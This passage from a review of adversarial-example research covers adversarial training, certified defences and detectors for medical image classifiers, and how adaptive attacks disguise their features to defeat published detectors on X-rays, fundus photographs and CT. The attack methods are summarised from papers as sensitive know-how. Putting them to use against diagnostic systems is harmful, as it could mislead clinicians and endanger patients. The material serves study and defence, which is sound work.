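Testing has also come to require a lot of computation. The long attack on Tiny ImageNet computes up to 40,000 gradients per picture, compared with ten for the short one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports robust accuracy on only a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures, citing limited computing resources.

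### The need for more data

More computing power does not help if the training set is too small. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a large network against PGD on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost every training picture correctly, but only 47% of new ones. Its accuracy on clean new pictures was about 87%, so its robustness had mostly failed to carry over to them.

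They used a simple mathematical model to explain why robustness should need more examples. Each image has d inputs. Images with one label scatter around an average image θ, whose inputs have a typical size of 1, and images with the other label scatter around −θ. The noise in each input can have a standard deviation as large as a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is still enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier uses the example's inputs as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the weak correct signal adds up over all the inputs.

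The same noise also helps the attacker. As with the earlier linear classifier, changing each input by ε shifts the score by ε times the total size of the weights, and noise makes the weights larger without making them more informative. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. Keeping robust error at 1% requires n to grow roughly in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better, however much computing power it has. The √d term is seven times larger for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 inputs, than for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072. Real images are not two noisy clouds, so the formula does not give the number of scans a hospital needs.

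In the same paper's second model, every input value is either −1 or +1, so rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough. MNIST is close to this case. Adding a rounding step to an MNIST network brought it near the best robustness then known at a perturbation budget of 0.1, but the same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Domain-specific preprocessing can therefore remove the need for extra examples, but only once someone has found a property of the images that it can use.

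Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, replied that most of the extra examples do not need labels. They split the robust error into two parts, one for whether the prediction stays the same under attack and one for whether it was right to begin with, and only the second requires labels. They showed that unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This could suit hospitals, whose archives hold many more scans than specialists have time to label for research.

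### The cost in accuracy

Kannan and colleagues included clean photographs in their training batches to protect accuracy on clean images, but that accuracy still fell. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some loss may be unavoidable even with unlimited data.

Their argument rests on a toy problem with two equally common labels. Each case has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose d is 10,000 and each shift is 0.03. One weak feature alone is nearly useless, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and falls on the correct side of zero more than 99% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate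 than one that relies on the strong feature. But an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.06 can shift the average of every weak feature to the wrong side of zero, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to below 1%. The same change barely affects the strong feature.

A case whose strong feature points to negative and whose weak features point to positive could be a clean positive with a misleading strong feature, as 5% of positives are, or an attacked negative, which an attacker can produce from 95% of negatives. No classifier can tell the two apart. Answering "positive" is right for the clean case but wrong for the attacked one, and attacked cases can be 19 times as common. A classifier with an error rate of δ on clean cases therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% accuracy on clean cases, its robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96%, at most 76%.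 A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked cases.

In medicine, the weak features that a robust classifier would have to ignore might be faint textures that carry diagnostic information. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on the full training sets lowered clean accuracy, and that allowing larger perturbations during training lowered it further. But with few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST.

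*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern among 18 ImageNet networks, where smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. Telling similar dog breeds apart requires sensitivity to small details, and an attacker can use that sensitivity.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) presents the main objection to the idea that accuracy and robustness inherently trade off. It reports that in real image collections, images with different labels lie well apart, so a classifier whose output changes slowly around each image can be both accurate and robust. The paper attributes the trade-off seen in practice to current training methods, which either fail to make the output change slowly enough or fail to generalise to new images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training,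 improved generalisation.

Their objection is weaker than it looks. Cases drawn from the toy problem are also far apart, because any two almost certainly differ by much more than 0.06 on at least one of 10,000 random features, yet no classifier for that problem can be both very accurate and robust. Gaps between the pictures in a finite collection therefore do not prove that such a classifier exists for new pictures, let alone that anyone can train one.

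More training data may not remove the loss of accuracy on clean images either. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that extra examples can raise or lower a robust model's accuracy on clean images, and cites a proof that they can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a gap between published robust models and undefended ones. Its robust CIFAR-10 models score between 82% and 94% on clean images, while its undefended reference scores 99.44%. A substantial gap remains when the two models share the same design.

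### What a guarantee covers

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might succeed. Randomised smoothing, the certified defence of Cohen and colleagues, does come with a proof and runs on networks large enough for ImageNet. Its guarantee for the most common label among the noisy copies covers every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

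Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input. The classifier assigns the most common label to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies, and the second most common to at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes about 2.33 and 0.01 becomes about −2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

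The attack on the linear classifier described earlier has a length of about 7.8, over 13 times 0.58. A change of length 0.58 spread evenly over all the inputs alters each by only 0.0015, less than half of one brightness level. The guarantee is more useful against an attacker who changes only a few pixels. For example, changing 100 pixels by 25 levels each gives a length of about 1.

A larger majority would not raise R enough. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, R would reach only about 0.95 at 99.9% confidence. More noise would increase R, but covering a length of 7.8 with the same 99% majority would require a σ of about 3.3, over three times the full range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues proved that no one can guarantee, from the vote shares alone, a larger R than the formula gives.

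They do point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. This makes sense for a dog that fills the frame, because a network can average over many neighbouring pixels, but the faint edge of a collapsed lung gives it far fewer pixels to average.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and certified more ImageNet photographs than Cohen and colleagues had at every perturbation length it tested. The longest was 3.5, less than half of 7.8.

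### Where the benchmarks stand now

Researchers now have a stronger standard test, AutoAttack. It is a fixed set of attacks that includes two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes and one attack that does not use gradients, so gradient masking alone should not defeat it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the benchmark researchers widely consider most reliable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under such attacks.

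On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% at the same budget for a 2023 RobustBench entry by Wang and colleagues. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* ranks that entry fifth, so the record is somewhat higher. The leading entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues, is a network of the same family with 94 layers instead of 70.

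Much of the gain seems to come from larger networks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small 18-layer network with ordinary PGD training scores 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists scores for the same small design with more elaborate training methods, including 50.09% for one from 2020 and 49.40% for one from 2023. A hospital that wants the higher scores would probably have to pay for a much larger network as well as the attack steps in its training.

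The scores also fall quickly as the budget grows. The small network drops from 46.95% at 8/255 to 22.29% at 16/255, the budget Kannan and colleagues used on ImageNet, and to 11.48% at 32/255. More classes also make the task harder. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the best robust model in *VanillaBench* scores 54% at 8/255.

Adversarial training on ImageNet is no longer an achievement in itself. *VanillaBench* includes 30 robust ImageNet models, and 29 of them used no extra training data. Adversarial training, the method that survived the 2018 audit, has also produced real progress on CIFAR-10. But Wang's network still misclassifies about 29% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, which have a fiftieth of the pixels of a typical ImageNet input.

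## Detectors for medical images, and attackers who know about them

Unlike adversarial training, a detector does not require retraining the classifier, so a hospital could in principle add one to software it already uses. The first results on medical images made detection look almost easy.

### Detection scores close to perfect

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used the same set-up as Finlayson and colleagues, with ResNet-50 classifiers for diabetic retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma. They ran four white-box attacks: FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without the random starting point) and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW, which works on the gap between the labels' scores). With a budget of 1/255, a single brightness level, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% on fundus photographs and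 chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin lesions. Attacks on everyday photographs often need a budget of more than 8/255.

They then tried to recognise the attacked images from the classifier's internal features. A network processes an image in a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features. In these classifiers, the last layer converts the final 128 features into scores for the labels.

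Kernel density, one of their four detectors, measures how closely an image's final features match those of training images with the same label. It takes the distance d between the image's features and those of each such training image, and averages e^(−d²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. The average should be lower for an attacked image than for a clean one, because fewer training images have similar features. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses an image's nearest neighbours in every layer to estimate how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The other two detectors are ordinary classifiers trained to separate clean images from attacked ones: a random forest that uses the final features, and a support vector machine that uses a coarsened version of them. All four need attacked images for training.

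The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the four attacks.

| Detector | Fundus photographs | Chest X-rays | Dermoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest on features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |
| LID | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |

The paper's headline figure, an AUROC above 0.98 against every attack on all three datasets, holds for kernel density and the random forest but not for the other two detectors. Their lowest scores all came from FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. The results are still remarkable compared with those on everyday photographs, where, according to Ma and colleagues, the best detectors often scored below 0.8 against some of the same attacks.

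Three of the four detectors did worst on skin images, as we would expect if standardised scans are easier to defend. But the skin detectors had at most 426 training images, compared with several thousand for each of the other two datasets, and the skin test set had only 107. The fourth detector, kernel density, worked very well on skin images.

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the other three, and every AUROC was 1.00. However, they used the same underlying images for training and testing, so these scores don't show how well the detectors would work on images from new patients.

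### Why attacked scans look abnormal inside the network

PGD alters the whole image, including parts that have nothing to do with the disease. Ma and colleagues mapped the regions that most influence a classifier's answer. The most influential region was the lesion on clean scans, but it moved to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis on attacked ones. In a photograph of a cat, it moved only from the ear to the face. They also found that clean medical images produce simple patterns in the network's deeper layers, often confined to a small area, so extra activity is easy to spot. They illustrated this with a few example images and did not measure it across the datasets, so their explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

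Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, give a mathematical reason. Take a network with two labels, "healthy" and "diseased", and an attacker who wants the answer "diseased". Let zᵢ be one of the final features, and let wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ be its weights in the scores for "healthy" and "diseased". The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to that feature is

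(1 − p₁) · (wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

where p₁ is the current probability of "diseased". The first factor is always positive and the second never changes. At every step, therefore, the attack pushes each feature in the same direction, whatever the image shows. After many steps the features lie far outside the range that clean images produce. This would explain why a detector trained on one attack recognises the others, and perhaps why FGSM, which takes only one step, was the hardest to catch.

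The formula applies equally to photographs of cats and dogs, but in experiments by Yao and colleagues, the features of medical images moved further. With a budget of 1/256, they could raise the average value of one deep layer from 0.375 to 2.048 on fundus photographs, but only from 0.190 to 0.264 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, which could account for some of the difference. But *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, found that the features of fundus photographs and chest X-rays also moved more than those of ImageNet photographs.

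### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If the suspicion scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, its AUROC is about 0.996. Now suppose that a group of hospitals runs 1,000,000 scans through it and that attackers have altered 100 of them:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.98 = 98
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995
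- Share of alarms that are right: 98 / (98 + 49,995), or about 0.2%

Staff would have to investigate about 500 alarms to find one attack, and would probably stop taking the alarms seriously. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch only about 90% of attacks at this false-alarm rate.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how often people attack medical images, which nobody knows. If one scan in a hundred were an attack, about 17% of the alarms would be right. An insurer that screens only suspicious claims might see attacks that often, but a hospital that screens everybody probably would not.

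For half of the alarms to be right in the original example, the detector could flag only about one clean scan in 10,000. The experiments so far are too small to show such a low rate. The largest test set used by Ma and colleagues had at most 2,129 clean images. Even if a detector flagged none of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.14%, which allows up to about 1,400 false alarms per million scans.

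All of this assumes that the attacker makes no effort to avoid detection.

### Attacks built to look normal

Ma and colleagues warned that someone might design attacks with features indistinguishable from normal ones, and Yao and colleagues did so. Their attack aims to produce a wrong diagnosis while making the image's features at every layer fall where those of clean images with that diagnosis usually fall. The attacker has the classifier's parameters and a collection of clean images but does not know which detector is in use, so the attack is not tailored to a particular detector. An attacker who also knew the detector should do at least as well.

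They tested it with a budget of 1/256 on fundus photographs and on chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. The disguised PGD attack still changed the diagnosis on 99.5% of the fundus photographs and 90.9% of the X-rays. The table compares ordinary PGD with the disguised version. "Caught" is the share of attacked images that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 10% of clean ones.

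| Detector | Fundus: AUROC | Fundus: caught | X-ray: AUROC | X-ray: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.99 → 0.73 | 98.6% → 13.2% | 1.00 → 0.82 | 100% → 50.5% |
| LID | 1.00 → 0.73 | 98.6% → 35.5% | 1.00 → 0.49 | 100% → 1.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.00 → 0.04 | 100% → 0% | 1.00 → 0.00 | 100% → 0% |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 → 0.23 | 99.5% → 0% | 1.00 → 0.06 | 100% → 0% |
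| Neural network | 1.00 → 0.59 | 100% → 8.2% | 1.00 → 0.34 | 100% → 0% |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 0.62 → 0.36 | 9.1% → 0% | 0.49 → 0.26 | 22.7% → 0% |

The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average clean image, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. Its AUROC of 0.00 on X-rays means every disguised image looked more typical than every clean one. A defender could flag images that look too typical, but the attacker could then presumably aim for an ordinary distance from the average. Bayesian uncertainty, which measures how much the scores vary when random features are switched off, was already poor at detecting ordinary PGD.

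Running several detectors together would have helped a hospital against older attacks, which targeted one detector at a time, but the general disguise weakened all of them at once. On fundus photographs, an older attack aimed at the kernel density detector lowered its score to 0.52 but left the neural network detector at 0.95.

The experiment also turns the apparent advantage of medical images around. The 2023 version compared chest X-rays with CIFAR-10 photographs, giving the attacker a budget of 1/256 on the X-rays and 8/256 on the photographs. These are the AUROCs for ordinary and disguised BIM attacks:

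| Detector | CIFAR-10, budget 8/256 | Chest X-rays, budget 1/256 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.76 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.71 |
| LID | 0.81 → 0.59 | 1.00 → 0.49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.97 → 0.88 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| Neural network | 1.00 → 0.87 | 1.00 → 0.32 |

All five detectors did at least as well on X-rays as on photographs against the ordinary attack. Four of them did worse on X-rays against the disguised attack, even though the perturbations allowed on X-rays were only an eighth of the size. Yao and colleagues attribute both results to the features of medical images being easy to move, so that the ordinary attack pushes them far out of range, while the disguised attack lets the attacker put them anywhere.

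They found the same on CT, using a third dataset of 1,486 brain scans from a partner hospital, each labelled with one of four causes of bleeding. Every detector they tried on it had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD, but between 0.00 and 0.76 against the disguised version. Whole CT volumes were also easier to attack than flat images. Shrinking the volumes to an eighth of the inputs made them noticeably harder to attack, as we would expect from the arithmetic of the linear classifier.

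An attacker without the parameters did somewhat less well. When Yao and colleagues built the attack on a substitute ResNet-50 and raised the budget to 4/256, it changed 68% of fundus diagnoses and 76% of X-ray diagnoses. Detector AUROCs ranged from 0.09 to 0.78 on fundus photographs and from 0.11 to 0.89 on X-rays. The substitute had the same design and training data as the target, which favours the attacker.

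### Five published defences under adaptive attack

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, went further and gave the attacker knowledge of the defence. They argue this is realistic in medicine because diagnostic software is sold commercially, so an attacker can buy a copy and extract the model from it.

They rebuilt five defences from papers at well-known conferences. Xin Li and Dongxiao Zhu's detector, MGM (for multivariate Gaussian model), fits a single bell-shaped distribution to the final features of clean images and flags any image that lies far from it. It needs no attacked images for training. GMM, a later detector by the same two researchers and a colleague, fits a separate distribution for each label and combines this with an adversarially trained classifier. The other three defences, which are not detectors, are an ensemble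 that averages the predictions of several networks, a denoiser embedded inside the network, and added layers of radial basis functions (RBF), whose outputs depend on how close their input is to learned reference points.

For each defence, Levy and colleagues repeated the attack from the original paper, then ran their own with the same limit on perturbation size. All scores are percentages. The first six rows show accuracy. The last two show segmentation scores, which measure how well the network's outline of a tumour or lesion overlaps with the correct one.

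| Defence | Images | Clean | Attacked, no defence | Defended, original attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM detector | Chest X-ray | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Denoiser | Chest X-ray | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| RBF | Chest X-ray | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| GMM detector | Chest X-ray | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| GMM detector | Retinal OCT | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
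| RBF | Brain MRI | 82.9 | 23.9 | 39.8 | 18.5 |
| RBF | Dermoscopy | 77.6 | 43.9 | 83.3 | 22.1 |

The chest X-rays came from two large public collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health and one from the Radiological Society of North America. The lung CT images were crops of nodules from the LUNA16 collection, and the brain MRI scans came from 110 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to produce cross-sections of the retina. The skin images came from a challenge run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration.

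Against Li and Zhu's detector, the attacker aimed for a wrong label and for features close to the centre of those of clean images. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0, and a simplified stand-in for its formula worked just as well for the attack as the exact one. The ensemble was no harder to defeat. Levy and colleagues attacked its members separately and combined the results, and a single-step attack was enough to bring it down to 0%. The denoiser had been claimed to protect only against attackers without its parameters, so Levy and colleagues crafted their images on copies they had trained themselves. Accuracy still fell to 3%.

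The GMM and RBF defences kept between 14% and 23%. Levy and colleagues attributed this to gradients that were harder to compute. That explanation is worrying because it suggests gradient masking. GMM's adversarial training may have contributed some real robustness, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of masking.

The rows for the ensemble and RBF are weaker evidence than those for the two detectors and the denoiser. The ensemble's original networks performed poorly on the data available to Levy and colleagues, who substituted another design. They did the same for RBF after failing to obtain the original code. The RBF results are also odd. Under the original attack, the defended X-ray network did worse than the undefended one, and the skin network scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. For the detectors and the denoiser, Levy and colleagues kept the original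 designs and got scores close to the published ones before running their own attacks.

Six of the eight rows are radiology: four of chest X-rays, one of lung CT and one of brain MRI. Each of the five defences failed on at least one of these image types. Chest X-rays are taken in a fixed position, yet the best score on them under adaptive attack was 22.9%, so standardised images are not enough to make a defence safe. But none of the five defences relies on where the heart or ribs should be, so the table does not test that approach. It also does not show whether defences do worse on skin images, because the only skin experiment was about outlining lesions and used the least reliable of the five reconstructions.

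Levy and colleagues concluded that hospitals should secure their networks and digitally sign images instead of relying on defences of this kind.

### Medical Aegis

The most ambitious reply to the disguised attack was *Medical Aegis* (Yao, He and Zhou, 2021), by some of the people who had built that attack. It described a detector that they believed was the first to withstand strong adaptive attacks on medical images.

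Medical Aegis relies on an attacker having less control over a network's early layers than over its late ones. With a budget of 4/256, an attack on fundus photographs could raise the average feature in an early layer by only 7%, compared with 481% just before the final layer. Compressing the image first as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, cut the late-layer increase to 54% at one quality setting. Medical Aegis therefore compresses each image before passing it to the classifier. A separate neural network for each label then checks the features from early and late layers together for signs of an attack. During training, PGD repeatedly generates attacks against these detectors. This is adversarial training applied to the detectors, and it leaves the diagnostic network unchanged. Compression at the chosen setting barely affected diagnosis, lowering one reported score from 99.7 to 99.6.

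The test was better than most. The strongest attacker had the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, attacked them together in 100 steps with a perturbation budget of 16/256, and used a smooth approximation to get past the compression. Across two image types (fundus photographs and chest X-rays) and two network designs, the lowest AUROC under any adaptive attack was 0.987 with compression and 0.90 without it. The early layers also mattered. Against the strongest attack, a detector that used only the deepest of four layers had an AUROC of 0.42, while one that used only the shallowest had 0.999.

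The adaptive attacks cannot have been as strong as possible, because an attacker who knows about the detector should never do worse than one who doesn't. Yet the complete system's lowest AUROC, 0.923, came from an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack that ignored the detector, on fundus photographs. Yao and colleagues acknowledged the drop and guessed that the detector had become too specialised in the attacks used to train it. They also ran the adaptive attacks at only one budget, a large one. An attack that changes the image less than this budget allows may leave fewer traces.

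Tramèr's proof gives another way to check the claim. If a detector caught every harmful change up to 16/256 while passing 90% of clean images, the proof would imply that a classifier exists with close to 90% accuracy under any attack up to 8/256. After years of work, the best CIFAR-10 networks are still well short of that. The comparison is not exact, because telling pneumonia from healthy lungs may be easier than sorting photographs into ten classes. But undefended medical classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy at 1/255, and the claimed result seems more likely to come from an incomplete adaptive attack, like those that Tramèr and colleagues exposed in 2020, than from such a large advance.

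Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a replication of the test. Medical Aegis was not among the five defences that Levy and colleagues attacked. All three of its inventors also worked on the 2023 paper about disguised attacks. That paper describes the weaknesses of medical detectors and expresses hope for stronger ones, but does not mention that they had already proposed one.

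*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) tested attacks that use an image generator to alter the scan, so the change need not resemble added noise. JPEG compression and smoothing improved the diagnostic AUROC only modestly. The experiment did not include a detector. Medical Aegis might still detect such images from their features, but its compression step would probably help less.

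### A detector from 2026

Adaptive tests of medical detectors still seem to be rare. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, a recent paper, proposes a simple detector but does not test it adaptively. The detector adds a little random noise to the image and runs the classifier again. The output should barely change for a clean image, but should move back towards the true label for an attacked one. The detector repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation seen on clean images.

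The researchers tested the detector on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and fundus photographs, using three network designs and four attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. It caught about 96% of attacked X-rays, 97% of attacked MRI scans and 92% of attacked fundus photographs. At the average rates, if 100 of a million scans were attacked, the detector would raise about 30,000 false alarms and 95 true ones.

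Those averages exclude attacks that failed and images the classifier had already misclassified. When the researchers included both for one X-ray network, the detector caught 86.1%.

The bigger weakness is that each attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. This leaves the image just across the boundary between the labels, where a small disturbance can move it back, as happened with the handwritten digits of Graese and colleagues. In the linear classifier described earlier, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 per input typically shifts the score by only about 0.01. That might reverse an attack that stops just below zero, but it would have almost no effect on one that continues to −1. Real networks are not linear, so noise may disturb a stronger attack more than this calculation suggests.

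Only an adaptive test could settle the matter, and the researchers did not run one. They write in one place that an attack resistant to noise would be difficult to create, and in their conclusion that nobody can craft an adaptive attack at all. But random noise is an old defence, and several randomised defences failed the 2018 audit.

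## Adversarial training and detection on cancer scans

Researchers mostly from Yale School of Medicine tested both adversarial training and detectors on the same three kinds of cancer scan. They also varied the perturbation budget, which shows how much each defence depends on the size of the attack.

### How little it takes to fool the classifiers

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2022), in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, trained three classifiers to predict whether a lesion was malignant. The first used 2,600 lung nodules from 1,018 chest CT scans, the second used 1,696 lesions from mammograms, and the third used 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans of 831 patients. All three were VGG16 networks, an older convolutional design. For comparison, the researchers trained the same design on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

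They attacked every classifier with FGSM, BIM and PGD, using ten steps for the last two. The study's preprint, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* (2021), gives these accuracies under white-box PGD:

| Budget | CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.41% | 76.43% | 93.64% | 99.13% | 86.13% |
| 0.001 | 41.84% | 45.36% | 61.36% | 99.06% | 85.29% |
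| 0.002 | 26.92% | 27.68% | 24.32% | 99.05% | 81.93% |
| 0.004 | 25.64% | 23.93% | 6.36% | 99.01% | 71.90% |
| 0.006 | 25.64% | 23.57% | 6.36% | 98.92% | 59.98% |

An attack budget of 0.002, about half a brightness level in an ordinary image file, was enough to ruin the accuracy of all three medical classifiers. Attacks on CIFAR-10 needed a budget above 0.01 to fool the network on most images, and attacks on MNIST needed more than 0.07.

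Joel and colleagues suggest that medical images are more vulnerable because they are standardised, or because the networks have more parameters than the task needs. But image size could explain much of the difference in vulnerability. The CT and MRI classifiers took 224 by 224 pixel images, so the attacker had far more pixels to change than in MNIST and CIFAR-10. A fairer comparison would use everyday photographs of the same size.

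The MRI classifier had the largest fall of the three medical classifiers, but it was not the most sensitive. At a budget of 0.001, each lost between 31 and 34 percentage points, which was about two thirds of the CT classifier's eventual loss but little more than a third of the MRI classifier's. The MRI classifier fell further mainly because it started higher.

The lowest accuracies in the table are also misleading. The mammogram classifier's 23.57% is exactly the share of mammograms it got wrong before the attack, and the same is true of the 6.36% for MRI. The attack probably reversed every answer, which made the wrong ones right because there are only two labels. This would happen if the attack software pushed each image away from the classifier's own answer rather than from the correct label. An attacker who knew the correct diagnosis would leave the misclassified scans alone, and accuracy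 would be 0%. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* repeats the figures for a budget of 0.004 without this qualification.

Sensitivity can also vary between diseases on the same kind of scan. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* describes FGSM attacks on an MRI brain tumour classifier. At the middle of three budgets, the attack changed 83.4% of the predictions for meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, but 33.9% of those for glioma. Random noise of the same size changed none. These budgets are in standard deviations of brightness, so they cannot be compared with those in the table.

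### What adversarial training restored

Joel and colleagues then retrained their classifiers on batches that were half clean scans and half scans attacked with seven-step PGD. They used a different training budget for each kind of scan and reported results at a test budget of 0.002:

| Scan | Training budget | Original, no attack | Original, PGD | Retrained, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 0.003 | 75.4% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
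| Mammogram | 0.002 | 76.4% | 27.7% | 63.4% |
| Brain MRI | 0.004 | 93.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

On attacked scans, the retrained classifiers recovered much of the lost accuracy, coming within 6 to 13 points of the original accuracy on clean scans. But the test budget never exceeded the training budget, and it amounts to half a brightness level. Accuracy fell as the test budget grew. Training with a larger budget helped only up to a point, beyond which the network failed to learn and did badly on both clean and attacked scans.

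Earlier attempts had given mixed results. Joel and colleagues cite Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, who found that adversarial training generally did not help on skin images, retinal OCT or chest X-rays. Joel and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in training method, such as whether it used one-step or multi-step attacks.

They also used attacks to find scans that a classifier should not handle alone. For each test scan, they found the smallest PGD budget that changed the classifier's answer, then removed the most sensitive fifth of scans. Accuracy on the rest rose from 75.4% to 81.3% for CT, from 76.4% to 80.1% for mammograms and from 93.6% to 98.8% for MRI. The removed fifth must have contained about 85% of the MRI classifier's mistakes, but only 39% of the CT classifier's and 33% of the mammogram classifier's. A hospital could send such borderline scans to a radiologist.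 This would be a weak defence, though, because an attacker can push a scan far enough past the decision boundary that it no longer looks borderline.

### Large perturbations caught, small ones missed

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, again used the same three collections and the VGG16 design, and added five detectors. Two were networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and retrained to label a scan as clean or attacked. The other three passed features from a DenseNet-121 to a simpler classifier (logistic regression, a support vector machine or a random forest). All five examined the scan independently of the diagnostic network, whereas the detectors of Ma and colleagues had used features from inside it.

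All five detectors were trained on clean scans and scans attacked with BIM. The table gives the share of test scans that each detector labelled correctly. Half of the test scans were clean and half were attacked with BIM, so guessing would score 50%. The first figure in each cell is for a budget of 0.004 and the second is for 0.008.

| Detector | CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.2% → 99.3% | 100% → 100% | 85.8% → 88.4% |
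| DenseNet-121 | 98.4% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 100% | 75.8% → 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% → 92.3% | 69.8% → 83.0% | 87.0% → 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% → 91.4% | 68.7% → 80.6% | 81.3% → 84.1% |
| Random forest | 81.2% → 89.1% | 61.7% → 75.9% | 70.9% → 97.9% |

The detectors generally did a little better against PGD. The paper's headline figures, for ResNet-50 against PGD at 0.004, are 100% for CT and mammograms and 90.0% for MRI. No kind of scan was easiest for every detector. MRI was hardest for the two full networks, while mammograms were hardest for the three simpler methods at 0.004.

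Some of the high scores come with many false alarms. At 0.008, the support vector machine scored exactly 84.1% on MRI against all three attacks. The clean half of the test was the same each time, so the classifier probably caught every attacked scan and wrongly flagged about 32% of the clean ones. By the same reasoning, the random forest at its best probably flagged about 4.2% of clean MRI scans.

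Accuracy rose with the budget because a larger perturbation moves the image's features further from those of clean scans. Joel and colleagues describe a threshold below which detection becomes unreliable. The threshold depends largely on how the detector was trained. Training on smaller perturbations helps the detector catch smaller attacks, until clean and attacked scans become too similar for it to learn the difference.

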